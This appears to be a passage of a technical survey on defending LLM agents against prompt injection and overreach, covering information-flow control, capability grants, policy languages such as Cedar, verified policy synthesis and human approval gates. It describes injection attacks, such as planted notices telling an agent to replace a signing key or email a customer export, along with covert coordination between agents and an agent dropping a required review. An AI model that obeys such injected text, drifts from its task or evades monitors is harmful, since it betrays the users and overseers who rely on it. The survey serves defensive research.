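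However, the program can only apply rules that someone has written. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that agents can coordinate through messages that look harmless even to an observer who reads all of them. A closure computed from the declared channels would miss this coordination.

### CaMeL: a program written before the data arrives

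R4 calls for information-flow control, which labels data by secrecy or trust and restricts where labelled data may go. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, combines it with a plan that the attacker can't change. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a program. A special interpreter runs the program, and a separate model without tools extracts facts from documents when the program asks for them. For the release assistant, the program might look like this:

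```
rows  = read_export()
plan  = extract(rows, "Which plan do the affected accounts use?")
notes = "Fixes a bug on the " + plan + " plan"
publish(approved_build, notes)
```

An instruction in the export to email the file to a stranger can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never reads the export. But the instruction can still corrupt the value of `plan`, so the interpreter records where each value came from. The record shows that `notes` depends on `plan`, and `plan` on the export, so a policy attached to `publish` can block the call.

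The program is generated from a request that the user vouches for, but nothing proves that it does what the user meant. People still write the policies for the tools. The generated code must also stay simple. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL accepts a subset of Python without user-defined or recursive functions.

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes CaMeLoT, a successor that adds rules about order. CaMeLoT translates an agent's plan into a finite-state system and checks temporal policies, such as R1, on that system before execution.

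### FIDES: labels on an ordinary agent loop

An agent often can't choose its next step until it has read something. FIDES, the system presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), therefore lets the model pick one call at a time, as usual, and labels everything it handles. One label records whether data is trusted, and another lists the people who may read it. Data derived from two sources is trusted only if both sources are, and only people on both lists may read it. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read the export, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a bug report, only Ben and Chloe may read a text that draws on both.

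The conversation has a label too. Once the model has read an untrusted email, everything it proposes counts as untrusted, and soon it can't do anything important. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted data in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents, or have an isolated model answer a question about them.

The isolated model's answer can be restricted to a particular type. For example, to find out whether an email asks for a meeting, the agent needs only a yes or no. FIDES includes the type in the label, so a policy can let the agent act on an untrusted yes or no while blocking it from acting on untrusted text.

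Costa and colleagues use two basic policies. An action with consequences must come from a trusted context, and a call may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. They also work out what label tracking can enforce, which is safety properties plus a condition called explicit secrecy. Take two data stores, *d*₁ and *d*₂, that differ only in their secrets, and let *g* be the combined effect of the steps that the agent actually took. Explicit secrecy requires that

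`if d₁ and d₂ agree on public data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) agree on public data`

Because *g* is the same on both sides, the condition ignores how the agent chose those steps. Suppose the assistant rolls back a release only when the export shows that a bank is affected. An outsider who notices the rollback learns something about the export, even though nothing copied from it has left the machine. Non-interference would rule out this leak, but Costa and colleagues say enforcing it would essentially mean forbidding every publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret. The overly strict monitor applies that rule, which would stop the release assistant from publishing.

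FIDES was tested on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policies, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the policies on, no real attack succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. To show how much the policies limited the agents, the next table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Set-up | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
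| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four domains, the protected agent completed 50% of tasks and the unprotected one 84%. This is a large drop, though hiding data in variables recovers some of the tasks that an ordinary agent fails under the policies. Stronger models also handle the variables better. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some of the failures are correct refusals, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

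FIDES relies on people to write the policies and assign the labels. In this test, Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use, but a company has no list of the fields attackers will use. Labels can also get lost when an agent starts other programs. Tether addresses this by following labels through system calls.

### Letting a compiler check the agent's code

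Odersky and colleagues do the check before the code runs. In their system, TACIT, the agent writes small programs in Scala 3, a language whose compiler can track capabilities. Each function's type lists the capabilities the function can use. A function whose list is empty is pure, so it can compute a result but can't write a file or send a message.

TACIT wraps secret data in a container that accepts only pure functions. If the customer export is in such a container, the compiler treats these two lines differently:

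```
export.map(text => countAffected(text))   // compiles
export.map(text => network.send(text))    // rejected: uses network
```

The result of the first line also stays in a container. If the agent prints it, the user's screen shows the number, but the agent receives only a placeholder. The agent can pass a secret document to a trusted local model to summarize, and the summary also comes back in a container.

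This is stricter than FIDES. The agent never reads the export, so its choices can't depend on the contents except through side channels such as timing, which Odersky and colleagues exclude. The assistant could enforce R4 this way and still tell its user whom the bug affects. But it couldn't decide by itself to delay a release on the grounds that an important customer is on the list.

Odersky and colleagues ran two models through 131 safety trials each, with injected instructions, direct requests for secrets, and false claims of authority. Neither model leaked anything with the containers, but without them Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Writing typed code didn't make agents noticeably worse at their work. Three models gained between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points on τ²-bench, and the one model tested on real software bugs dropped from 43.3% to 41.7%.

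Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo and compared its results with CaMeL's published ones. The figures are percentages of tasks completed, except in the last column, which gives the number of successful attacks out of 963.

| Model | System | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8 | 53.8 | 48.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 64.3 | 0 |
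| o4-mini | CaMeL | 62.5 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 74.3 | 1 |
| o4-mini | TACIT | 59.0 | 52.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 | 1 |

The TACIT paper describes its scores as comparable to CaMeL's, but that is generous for o4-mini on the workspace and Slack tasks. TACIT's single security failure was harmless. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews in which the attacker had recommended another, and the benchmark counted this as a failure because it searches for that text.

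The agent generates the code, and the compiler checks it against types that people wrote. The reusable library has about 1,000 lines, and each new set of tools needs a few hundred more. Agents can help draft the tool descriptions, but people have to review them and decide which folders are secret. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the underlying type system, but not yet for the restricted version of Scala that agents must use. The compiler's guarantee also doesn't cover outside programs that the agent starts.

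Two other proposals apply similar checks. In *LACUNA* (2026), a running program contains gaps that a model fills with code, and the Scala compiler checks each piece before it runs. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) combines three kinds of analysis into a checkable proof that a skill uses only the capabilities it declares. A skill can pass while declaring far more capabilities than it needs, so someone still has to judge whether the declaration is reasonable.

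### Generating the grants

CapScope, by Bouras and colleagues, generates the rights themselves for coding agents that split their work among an orchestrator that delegates, a runner that runs the tests and a patcher that edits the code. In their example, an attacker has planted a test file that prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and that the agent should replace it in `src/auth/keys.py`. A policy for the task as a whole has to allow this edit, because the repair requires permission to edit source code and no ordinary deny rule covers that file. But the runner, which reads the notice, doesn't need to edit anything.

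Before any agent reads the project's files, a language model receives the user's request and the list of file names and proposes which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code validates the proposal and compiles it into a fixed ceiling on rights for the whole task. When the orchestrator delegates a step to a helper, it requests rights for that helper, and CapScope grants only those within the ceiling. A requested capability is within the ceiling if the ceiling contains a capability that has the same effect (read, write or execute) and accepts every argument the requested one accepts.

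Bouras and colleagues planted attacks in five small Python projects and ran each of four policies 75 times, with the same model and division of work.

| Policy | Attacks carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| Generated for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

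The fixed list was almost useless because the attacks used ordinary-looking actions. Generating a policy for the task helped somewhat, and dividing the rights among the agents helped much more. The model was no harder to fool, since it still proposed the attacker's action in 34 of CapScope's runs. Some of the extra time went to further turns after refusals, but the measurements don't separate those turns from other causes, such as granting rights to helpers.

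This is the most direct answer so far to whether software can generate permission rules, but it comes from a small test with one model. The trusted request is a good source for the rules because an attacker can't edit it, but a model still has to guess what the request requires. In two of its seven failed repairs, CapScope had left out the right to edit the faulty code. All three successful attacks came through a project file of instructions for agents. Bouras and colleagues attribute such cases to grants that were wider than necessary, or to injected text that led to a grant the attacker wanted. Either way, the action was within the ceiling.

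CapScope isn't designed to enforce rules like R4, because an agent with permission to read one file and write another can copy data between them. It also isn't strictly a capability system in Dennis and Van Horn's sense, because the model still refers to files by name and the host looks up whether the agent may use them.

### Tokens written into a policy

In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), people write the grants by hand. A policy engine sits between the agent and its tools. If a proposed call passes the policy, the engine issues a signed token for one action on one resource, tied to a particular agent and session. The token expires quickly and can be used only a limited number of times. *Agenra* also limits use, through usage quotas. An agent can delegate a token, but the copy keeps the same action and resource, can't last longer or allow more uses, and permits fewer further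 delegations. A gateway checks the whole delegation chain, including revocations, before the call runs.

A grant for R1 might look like this in AgentCap's policy language:

```
grant publish {
  action: write
  resource: "releases"
  intent: [ship_update]
  requires: [ask_approval]
  ttl: 60s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [build]
}
```

The last line makes the engine reject a build identifier that comes only from untrusted text. The `requires` line is misleading because it only makes the engine check that the assistant has a valid token for `ask_approval`. Having that token means the assistant was allowed to ask for approval, not that anyone gave it. To enforce R1, the company would need to create a separate capability that exists only after a person approves.

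AgentCap also revokes rights automatically. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every refusal or suspicious result multiplies it by 0.7. By default, an agent loses its write access after two such events in a row and all its access after three. This quickly contains a hijacked agent. But MENTOR's experiments showed that blocked agents often repeat the same call, and a release assistant that did so after a failed check would lose its right to roll back.

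On AgentDojo's 949 attacked tasks, AgentCap cut the attackers' success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Without attacks, the agents' task completion rates fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points, respectively, a much smaller loss than with FIDES. The comparison with FIDES isn't quite fair, since the models differ and AgentCap's rules are more specific. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the rules from the benchmark's tool descriptions and user tasks, then froze them before the runs, whereas a company can't see its future tasks when it writes its rules. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o used arguments or data fields that the policy didn't cover.

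Before deployment, an analyser checks the policy for pairs of capabilities that together would leak secrets, and for rules that make legitimate work impossible. In a customer-service policy, it found that no agent could delete a customer, because the rules both required and prohibited the same combination of rights. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave generating policies from descriptions of legitimate work for future research.

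### Goals that the agent sets itself

An agent on a long task invents subgoals, and it can drift from the original task without using a forbidden tool. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent assigned to diagnose a failed deployment. It is allowed to select an unreviewed build, record a review, and direct live traffic to the selected build, but unreviewed code must not receive live traffic. After selecting the build, the agent adopts the new goal of getting the live service to respond and drops the review from its plan. A list of permitted actions can't prevent this, because directing traffic is also the last step of the correct plan.

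Zhu and Wang therefore treat a new subgoal as a request for authority. The person in charge, or a trusted policy service, approves a contract for the whole task that lists the required and forbidden states, the resources, the outstanding duties and the permitted sequences of actions. When the agent wants to add, replace or delegate a goal, it must submit structured evidence that the new plan stays within the contract; its own explanation of the goal gives it no authority. A checker outside the model verifies the evidence, and checks each action again just before it takes effect.

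The system allowed no forbidden state in 48 test cases where the plan had drifted, and it completed all 48 matching cases where the plan was legitimate. A checker used for comparison, which had the full history, the permitted sequences and the forbidden states, blocked every forbidden sequence but allowed every operation in 11 of the drifted cases. The plans in those 11 cases had errors that a sequence of actions doesn't show, such as the wrong resources or outdated information.

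The proofs cover one person in charge and a finite list of states and actions. Zhu and Wang deliberately don't translate ordinary language into contracts. Another program may draft the contract from the user's request, but the person or service that approves it has to notice if the draft omits the review.

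## Policy languages and synthesis by proposing and checking

Companies had to control who may do what long before they had agents, and many put the rules directly in their application code. In a to-do application, for example, the function that displays a list might check whether the user is an administrator or the list's owner, reader or editor. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) describe the problems with this in *Cedar*. A programmer can easily leave out a "not", an auditor has to read the program to find out what it permits, and adding a new kind of user means changing code in many places. A policy language moves the rules into separate files. The application sends each request to an engine, which reads the files and returns allow or deny.

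AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway that checks each of an agent's tool calls against policies in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed. The gateway blocks any call that the policies don't permit. It also removes tools that the policies would always deny before sending the agent its list of tools.

### The release assistant in Cedar

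A Cedar schema lists the things that policies can mention. One for the release assistant might look like this:

```
entity Agent;
entity Build { approved: Bool, rollbackApproved: Bool };
action publish appliesTo {
  principal: [Agent], resource: [Build], context: { marked: Bool }
};
action rollback appliesTo { principal: [Agent], resource: [Build] };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the context holds facts about that one request. Here `marked` is true if the release notes contain anything derived from the customer export. The company could then write three policies:

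```
permit (principal == Agent::"release-assistant",
        action == Action::"publish", resource)
when { resource.approved };

permit (principal == Agent::"release-assistant",
        action == Action::"rollback", resource)
when { resource.rollbackApproved };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"publish", resource)
when { context.marked };
```

The engine finds every policy that matches a request. It allows the request if at least one permit matches and no forbid does, regardless of the order of the policies. If a person has approved version 2.4 and the assistant tries to publish it with a customer's name in the notes, the first permit and the forbid both match, so the engine denies the request. If the assistant tries to publish the unapproved version 2.5, no policy matches, so the engine denies that request too.

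A forbid can fail when data is missing. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine ignores any policy that causes an error. This is harmless for a permit, but if a request arrived without `marked`, the engine would ignore the forbid and allow the notes to be published. Cedar therefore has a validator that checks policies against the schema before use. If the schema made `marked` optional, the validator would reject the forbid as written. It would accept the condition `context has marked && context.marked`, but a request without the field would still get through. It is safer to make the field mandatory, as the schema above does, and have the gate reject requests that lack it.

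### Where the history comes from

Cedar has no loops or stateful operations. The engine's decision depends only on the policies, the request and the data supplied with it. This is a problem for R1, because the assistant's request to publish version 2.4 is the same before and after the approval. The engine can deny the first request and allow the second only if some other program has changed `approved` in between. That program acts as the monitor for R1 by maintaining one bit per release, which Cedar only reads.

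It matters which program supplies each fact. AWS gives the example of a shop whose agent may grant bulk discounts to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter, but the model fills in the order size. In the release example, `approved` must come from the approval service, because a hijacked assistant could set it to true if it were an argument of the tool call.

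The company could use the same method to keep the agent from finishing while a rollback is due, as R3 requires. This would need a `finish` action and a stored fact that a rollback is due.

### Rego and CEL

Cedar is deliberately limited to make it easier to analyse. Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent, is more expressive but harder to analyse. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* describes it as an extension of Datalog, a logic-based query language, to nested data such as JSON. Policy authors can define their own concepts and search through data in ways that Cedar doesn't support. They also have to define what "allow" and "deny" mean, because Rego has neither built in.

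Cutler and colleagues point out that no algorithm can determine, for every pair of Datalog programs, whether they are equivalent. A tool that reliably compares Rego policies would therefore be hard to build. In their tests on three example applications, Cedar's engine was between 43 and 81 times as fast as Rego.

Missing data causes trouble in Rego as well. A comparison with a missing value is undefined, even if the comparison is "not equal", so a rule that denies a request when `input.label != "public"` doesn't apply to a request with no label.

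Google's Common Expression Language (CEL) is closer to Cedar. Programs embed short CEL expressions where they need a condition. According to Google's *Common Expression Language*, CEL runs in linear time, can't change data, and is deliberately not Turing-complete.

These differences affect how much anyone can learn about a policy written by a language model. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) has a model translate written policies into Rego. A translation counts as correct if it compiles, passes a style checker, allows the requests in one set of tests, and denies those in another. Such tests cover only the requests their author thought of.

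### Searching for one bad request

A solver can check all requests at once. Suppose a language model edits the first permit so that urgent fixes don't have to wait, and its condition becomes `resource.approved || resource.hotfix`. The company wants to know whether the new policy, A, allows anything forbidden by a simpler policy, B, under which only approved builds go out. The solver treats every fact about the request as an unknown and looks for values that make this formula true:

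`A(request) ∧ ¬B(request)`

For `publish`, leaving out the identity of the agent, this becomes:

`(approved ∨ hotfix) ∧ ¬marked ∧ ¬approved`

One solution is `approved = false`, `hotfix = true` and `marked = false`, which shows the company a request that the new policy would wrongly allow. If the formula had no solution, that would prove that A never allows anything B forbids, even with unlimited possible builds and agents.

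AWS has used this method on a large scale for years. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes the company's tool, Zelkova. In one example, policy X lets students read an exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and its answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova proves that Y allows everything X does. Y is more permissive, though, because it also lets strangers read the class roster.

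Zelkova's users write the properties they want to check in the same language as the policies themselves. To verify that people can read files only from the university's network, an administrator writes a policy that allows such reads and all unrelated actions. Zelkova then checks that the real policy allows nothing more. For a lower bound, the administrator writes a policy that allows the required access, and Zelkova checks that the real policy allows at least that much.

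Wildcards in file names make Zelkova's problem PSPACE-complete, so the worst cases are probably intractable. But Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds. The 2018 version returned only a verdict, and Backes and colleagues left generating a concrete request to future work. AWS has since built its IAM Access Analyzer on Zelkova, according to HCSS's *One-click Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services* (2020).

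Cedar's designers wanted a solver to settle every such question, and group membership was one of the difficulties. Teams can belong to other teams, but never in a circle. A solver without this information might report a false counterexample in which team A belongs to team B and B belongs to A. Ruling out circles in general requires a statement about all teams, and adding such statements makes the problem undecidable. But a policy refers to only finitely many users and teams, so Cedar's compiler rules out circles among those alone. Cutler and colleagues proved that this is enough. Translating and solving took 75 milliseconds on average for their three example applications.

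Comparing two policies in both directions shows whether the new one is equivalent, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a photo-sharing policy that lets people view their own photos and any public ones. A developer splits it into two permits and a rule that forbids access to private photos. The comparison shows that the new version, though it looks equivalent, is less permissive because the forbid rule also stops owners from viewing their own private photos.

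Google released a similar tool for CEL in August 2026, explicitly for policies that agents write. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives an example much like R1, in which a rule should keep privileged programs out of production unless someone has approved them or an administrator makes the request. The property to check consists of an assumption (the program is not approved and the requester is not an administrator) and an assertion (the result is false). The tool reports a violation and gives a request that causes it, because an earlier line allows every privileged production program. If a possible violation depends on a custom function that the tool can't interpret, it reports "Inconclusive". Users set how deeply the tool examines nested data, which limits the computation required.

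An analysis of a policy is useful only if the engine follows the same rules as the analysis. Cedar's developers proved their theorems about a Lean model of the engine, but the production engine is a separate Rust program. They run both on the same random inputs and compare the outputs, which has uncovered nearly two dozen bugs. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) argues that the match between model and engine still depends partly on tests, and instead generates C enforcement code with a machine-checked proof that it matches the specification.

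### From checking to synthesis

When a solver can check policies quickly, a program can synthesize one by repeatedly generating and checking candidates. In counterexample-guided synthesis, a generator proposes a candidate policy and a verifier searches for an input on which it violates the specification. If the verifier finds such a counterexample, it returns it to the generator, which proposes another candidate. The process ends successfully when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists.

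Classical generators store every counterexample and propose only candidates that handle all of them correctly. Each failure therefore permanently removes at least one candidate, so the search must end if there are finitely many candidates. A language model can also take counterexamples as input, but it can still repeat an earlier mistake, so the verifier has to check every candidate against the whole specification.

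AWS already uses a loop of this kind to help administrators write policies for agents. A language model translates their description into Cedar, the validator checks the result against a schema generated from the tool descriptions, and a solver looks for logical errors, such as a permit that can never match anyone because it requires a customer's tier to be both gold and platinum.

These signs reveal only mistakes that would be wrong in any policy, whatever the company wants. Suppose the model wrote `rollbackApproved` instead of `approved` in the permit for publishing. The policy would still be valid, allow some requests and deny others, and contain no contradiction. To find the error, the verifier needs a statement of what this policy should do.

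### AutoCedar's floors and ceilings

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into two stages. People first settle what the policy has to do, and then a language model searches for Cedar code that does it.

In the first stage, a model reads the requirements a short passage at a time and proposes small statements, which the paper calls atoms. Some define the vocabulary, such as that builds have an approval status, and the others describe behaviour. Each has a plain-English version for a reviewer, a formal version for the verifier, and a link to the passage it came from. AutoCedar keeps an atom only if the formal version passes automatic checks and the reviewer accepts the English one. If a statement about behaviour needs a fact that the schema lacks, AutoCedar repairs the schema before asking for approval.

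The approved statements about behaviour mainly take three forms. A *floor* is a set of requests that the policy must allow. A *ceiling* is the most that it may allow. A *liveness slice* is a set of requests of which at least one must remain possible. For the release assistant, the reviewer might approve these:

- **Ceiling:** Agents publish only approved builds.
- **Ceiling:** Agents publish only unmarked notes.
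- **Floor:** The release assistant can publish any approved build with unmarked notes.
- **Liveness slice:** The release assistant can roll back at least one build.

Write sem(*P*) for the set of requests that policy *P* allows. *P* meets the target if it satisfies three conditions:

```
sem(P) ⊆ sem(C)     for every ceiling C
sem(F) ⊆ sem(P)     for every floor F
sem(P) ∩ G ≠ ∅      for every liveness slice G
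```

Without floors and liveness slices, a policy that denied everything would pass. Ceilings and floors are Cedar policies, so the solver can check the first two conditions by searching for a single request that violates one of them, as Zelkova does.

Some targets are impossible to meet. For example, a floor that let the assistant publish *any* approved build would include builds with marked notes, which the second ceiling excludes. AutoCedar checks for such conflicts before the search begins and reports them to the reviewer, since the model couldn't resolve them by rewriting the policy.

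A target can also leave some permissions undecided. The one above doesn't specify whether another agent may publish an approved build. The ceilings permit this and the floor doesn't require it, so the verifier would accept a policy that allows it or one that forbids it. Such choices are left to the language model, and a wider gap between the ceilings and the floor leaves more of them. A reviewer who cares about the outcome has to add another ceiling or floor.

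### A repair message

In the second stage, the target is fixed and the model can't change it. The model proposes a policy, and AutoCedar converts any failed check into a message. If the model proposed the version with the exception for urgent fixes, the message might contain the following:

```
direction:       TIGHTEN
failed check:    ceiling "Agents publish only approved builds"
counterexample:  principal = release-assistant
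                 action    = publish
                 resource  = build 2.5 (approved: false, hotfix: true)
                 context   = (marked: false)
```

The first line is important because a counterexample alone doesn't show which way the policy is wrong, and a model that mixed up the two directions would make the policy worse. The policy allows too much if the counterexample is a request outside a ceiling, and too little if it is a request missing from a floor, in which case the message would say `LOOSEN`. For an empty liveness slice, the instruction is `EXPAND`. When a policy doesn't parse or has a type error, AutoCedar points to the faulty expression instead.

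AutoCedar also records earlier attempts, so it can alert the model to alternation between two errors. For example, the model might add a forbid that breaks a floor, then remove it and break a ceiling. These alerts partly make up for the model's inability to rule out old candidates.

### How well the search works

Vatsa and colleagues built CedarBench, a set of 221 tasks, each with written requirements, a schema and a finished target. They adapted 79 tasks from Cedar's official examples and wrote the other 142 themselves, on subjects such as delegation, time windows and emergency access. AutoCedar met the target on all 221 tasks with each of two models. GPT-5.5 on its low-effort setting needed 1.67 attempts on average and cost about 4 cents per task. Haiku 4.5 needed 2.51 attempts and cost about 2 cents.

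Haiku, the smaller model, benefited most. When Vatsa and colleagues gave the models only the requirements and the schema, with up to three tries to produce valid Cedar, Haiku met the full target on 3 of 221 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 176.

They also removed parts of AutoCedar to find out which ones mattered, using GPT-5.5 on 100 of the tasks:

| What the model received | Tasks solved | Mean violations left | Total cost |
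|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and schema, one attempt | 85 | 15.58 | $1.42 |
| The same plus the approved statements, one attempt | 84 | 0.27 | $1.62 |
| Repeated attempts with the verifier's own output | 94 | 0.10 | $5.73 |
| Repeated attempts with repair messages | 100 | 0.00 | $5.83 |

Giving the model the approved statements didn't increase the number of solved tasks, but it made the remaining failures much smaller. Most of the later improvement came from letting the model retry with feedback. The repair messages helped it solve the last six tasks with almost no extra overhead, though six is a small difference when the model's output varies from run to run.

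These tests show that the search works when someone has prepared a good target. A separate experiment tested the whole process, starting from written requirements for which Vatsa and colleagues had an independent reference policy. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. A language model had written these requirements from structured specifications, so they were clearer than most real documents.

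Of the 22 failed runs, three didn't finish. In the other 19, the policy met its target, but the target was wrong. Seventeen of those had a floor that included requests the reference denies, so the policy had to allow too much to pass the verifier. For a security tool, allowing too much is a worse error than denying too much, and a `LOOSEN` message would only push the model further towards it.

Real requirements were harder. Vatsa and colleagues took sentences about access from the documentation of a healthcare system, a conference manager and a course registration system, and used another group's annotations to determine the right decision for each of 316 requests. AutoCedar's policies decided 268 (85%) correctly, compared with 109 (34%) for direct generation. Vatsa and colleagues had to use some judgement to turn the annotations into concrete requests, but they did so without looking at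 either system's output.

In a blinded study, 14 readers compared excerpts from AutoCedar's policies with excerpts from directly generated ones. In 82 of 98 answers, they judged that AutoCedar's handled the request better. But the readers saw finished policies, so the study doesn't measure how often a reviewer would catch a wrong floor or ceiling, and everything else depends on both being correct.

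AutoCedar guarantees that the policy it returns lies within the approved ceilings, includes the approved floors, and passes the implemented liveness checks. The reviewer must judge whether the target captures what the company wants. Most similar tools still guarantee less than AutoCedar does. According to Vatsa and colleagues, the closest alternatives, AWS's policy authoring and a system by Mondl and colleagues, check generated Cedar only for generic faults.

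### Searching for a policy and solving a game

AutoCedar stops after a fixed number of attempts, 20 in the CedarBench tests. If it hasn't succeeded by then, a suitable policy may still exist. Solving a game, by contrast, ends with either a winning strategy or a proof that none exists.

The verifier also checks one request at a time, without accounting for what could happen afterwards. The Cedar policy at the start of this section lets the assistant publish without the advance rollback approval that the release game requires. AutoCedar would still accept this policy because none of the ceilings requires rollback approval for publishing.

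However, a game needs a finite model, whereas a Cedar policy can cover any number of builds, people and teams in a few lines that an auditor can read.

A company could use both by solving the small game about approvals and checks and turning the result into an additional ceiling, under which agents can publish a build only if `approved` and `rollbackApproved` are both true. The solver would then reject the original policy with a counterexample in which only the release has approval, and the model would have to add the missing condition.

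## Approval gates and changes of permission

The assistant can ask for approval, but approval can only come from its environment. A specification can require approval before a release. How much this protects the company depends on exactly what the person agreed to.

### What an approval covers

The next table gives five versions of R1, from loosest to strictest. *b* is a build and *c* is a complete call (build, release notes and audience). Rules with variables apply to every value of those variables. The table also uses two more past-time operators. `Y φ` is true if φ was true at the previous position. `φ S ψ` ("since") is true if ψ was true at some position up to now and φ has been true at every position after it.

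| The approval covers | Rule | A bad run that the rule still accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Any release | `¬publish W approve` | A person approves version 2.4, and the assistant publishes 2.4 and then 2.5. |
| One build | `G(publish(b) → O approve(b))` | A person approves a build for testers, and the assistant publishes it to every customer. |
| One exact call | `G(publish(c) → O approve(c))` | The check fails, the assistant rolls back, and it publishes the faulty build again. |
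| One exact call, once | `G(publish(c) → Y(¬publish(c) S approve(c)))` | A person approves on Friday, an incident starts on Saturday, and the assistant publishes on Monday. |
| One exact call, once, within an hour | `G(publish(c) → Y((¬publish(c) ∧ ¬expire(c)) S approve(c)))` | A person clicks "approve" without reading, and the assistant publishes ten minutes later. |

The run in the third row looks like this in full:

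`approve(c), publish(c), fail, approve_rollback, rollback, publish(c)`

Both publications have an earlier approval of the same call, so the third rule accepts the run. But the person agreed before anyone knew the build was faulty. The fourth rule rejects the second publication because the assistant has already published once since the approval.

The fourth rule also treats two approvals in a row as one. For two approvals to allow two publications, the gate has to count the unused approvals. An LTLf formula can count only up to a fixed limit, because its automaton has finitely many states, but an ordinary program can store the number. LTLf also can't measure elapsed time, so in the last row a clock supplies `expire(c)` an hour after the approval.

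It may also matter who approved an action and why. In the Azure SRE Agent, administrators can approve high-privilege actions, but the operators who manage the agent's shared settings cannot. Microsoft's engineers argue that an approval should cover the operation, its target and the evidence for it. An approval that named only the command and the machine would have permitted their agent's unsafe shutdown of a virtual machine. A gate can take evidence into account by cancelling the approval when a check result changes or goes out of date, which works formally like `expire(c)`.

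A stricter approval isn't always safer. The synthesized gate requires a person to approve a rollback in advance. If that approval can expire before the check finishes, the person might refuse to renew it, so a correct gate would have to block every release. The approval should therefore last until the release passes its check or the assistant rolls it back.

### How people approve

No version of R1 can prevent the run in the last row, because `approve` only records a click. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about what they do before approving an action. Their most common safeguard, used by 63%, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions. Yet 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share who did so for each type ranged from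 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

People who were careful in other ways were little or no better at reviewing actions before approving them. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% versus 43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more than other developers did.

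The survey relies on volunteers' reports of their own habits, and it didn't ask which actions they had already allowed in their settings. A quick approval can also be reasonable for a familiar, harmless command. Still, respondents who gave their agents more autonomy tended to review individual requests less closely, which is a bad sign for approval gates.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found a similar split. In its survey of software practitioners, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully and 33.6% said they skimmed them. One interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely. The paper also cites a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among Claude Code users. That rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may have deserved approval. But it means a harmful request usually arrives after a long run of harmless ones, and people pay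 less attention to warnings they see repeatedly.

Microsoft's engineers run an agent in production that can read freely, needs a person's approval for every change, and cannot delete anything. They consider this safe, but they complain that the person is still operating the system one click at a time, and a single incident can involve hundreds of tool calls. They are now building a separate guard that scores each proposed change by its operation, target and evidence, lets low-risk changes through, and sends the others to a person. They describe the guard as the least settled part of their design.

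The stricter rules in the table make the fatigue worse. If an approval covers one exact call, correcting a typo in the release notes requires another approval. A company will probably benefit more from having fewer approvals that people actually read, so it makes sense to save exact-call approval for actions like `publish` that customers notice at once. The information shown in the request may also matter. Developers who inspected diffs, which list the changed lines, were less likely to approve sensitive actions such as destructive commands without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest previewing an action's effects in the same way, but they only hypothesize that this would help.

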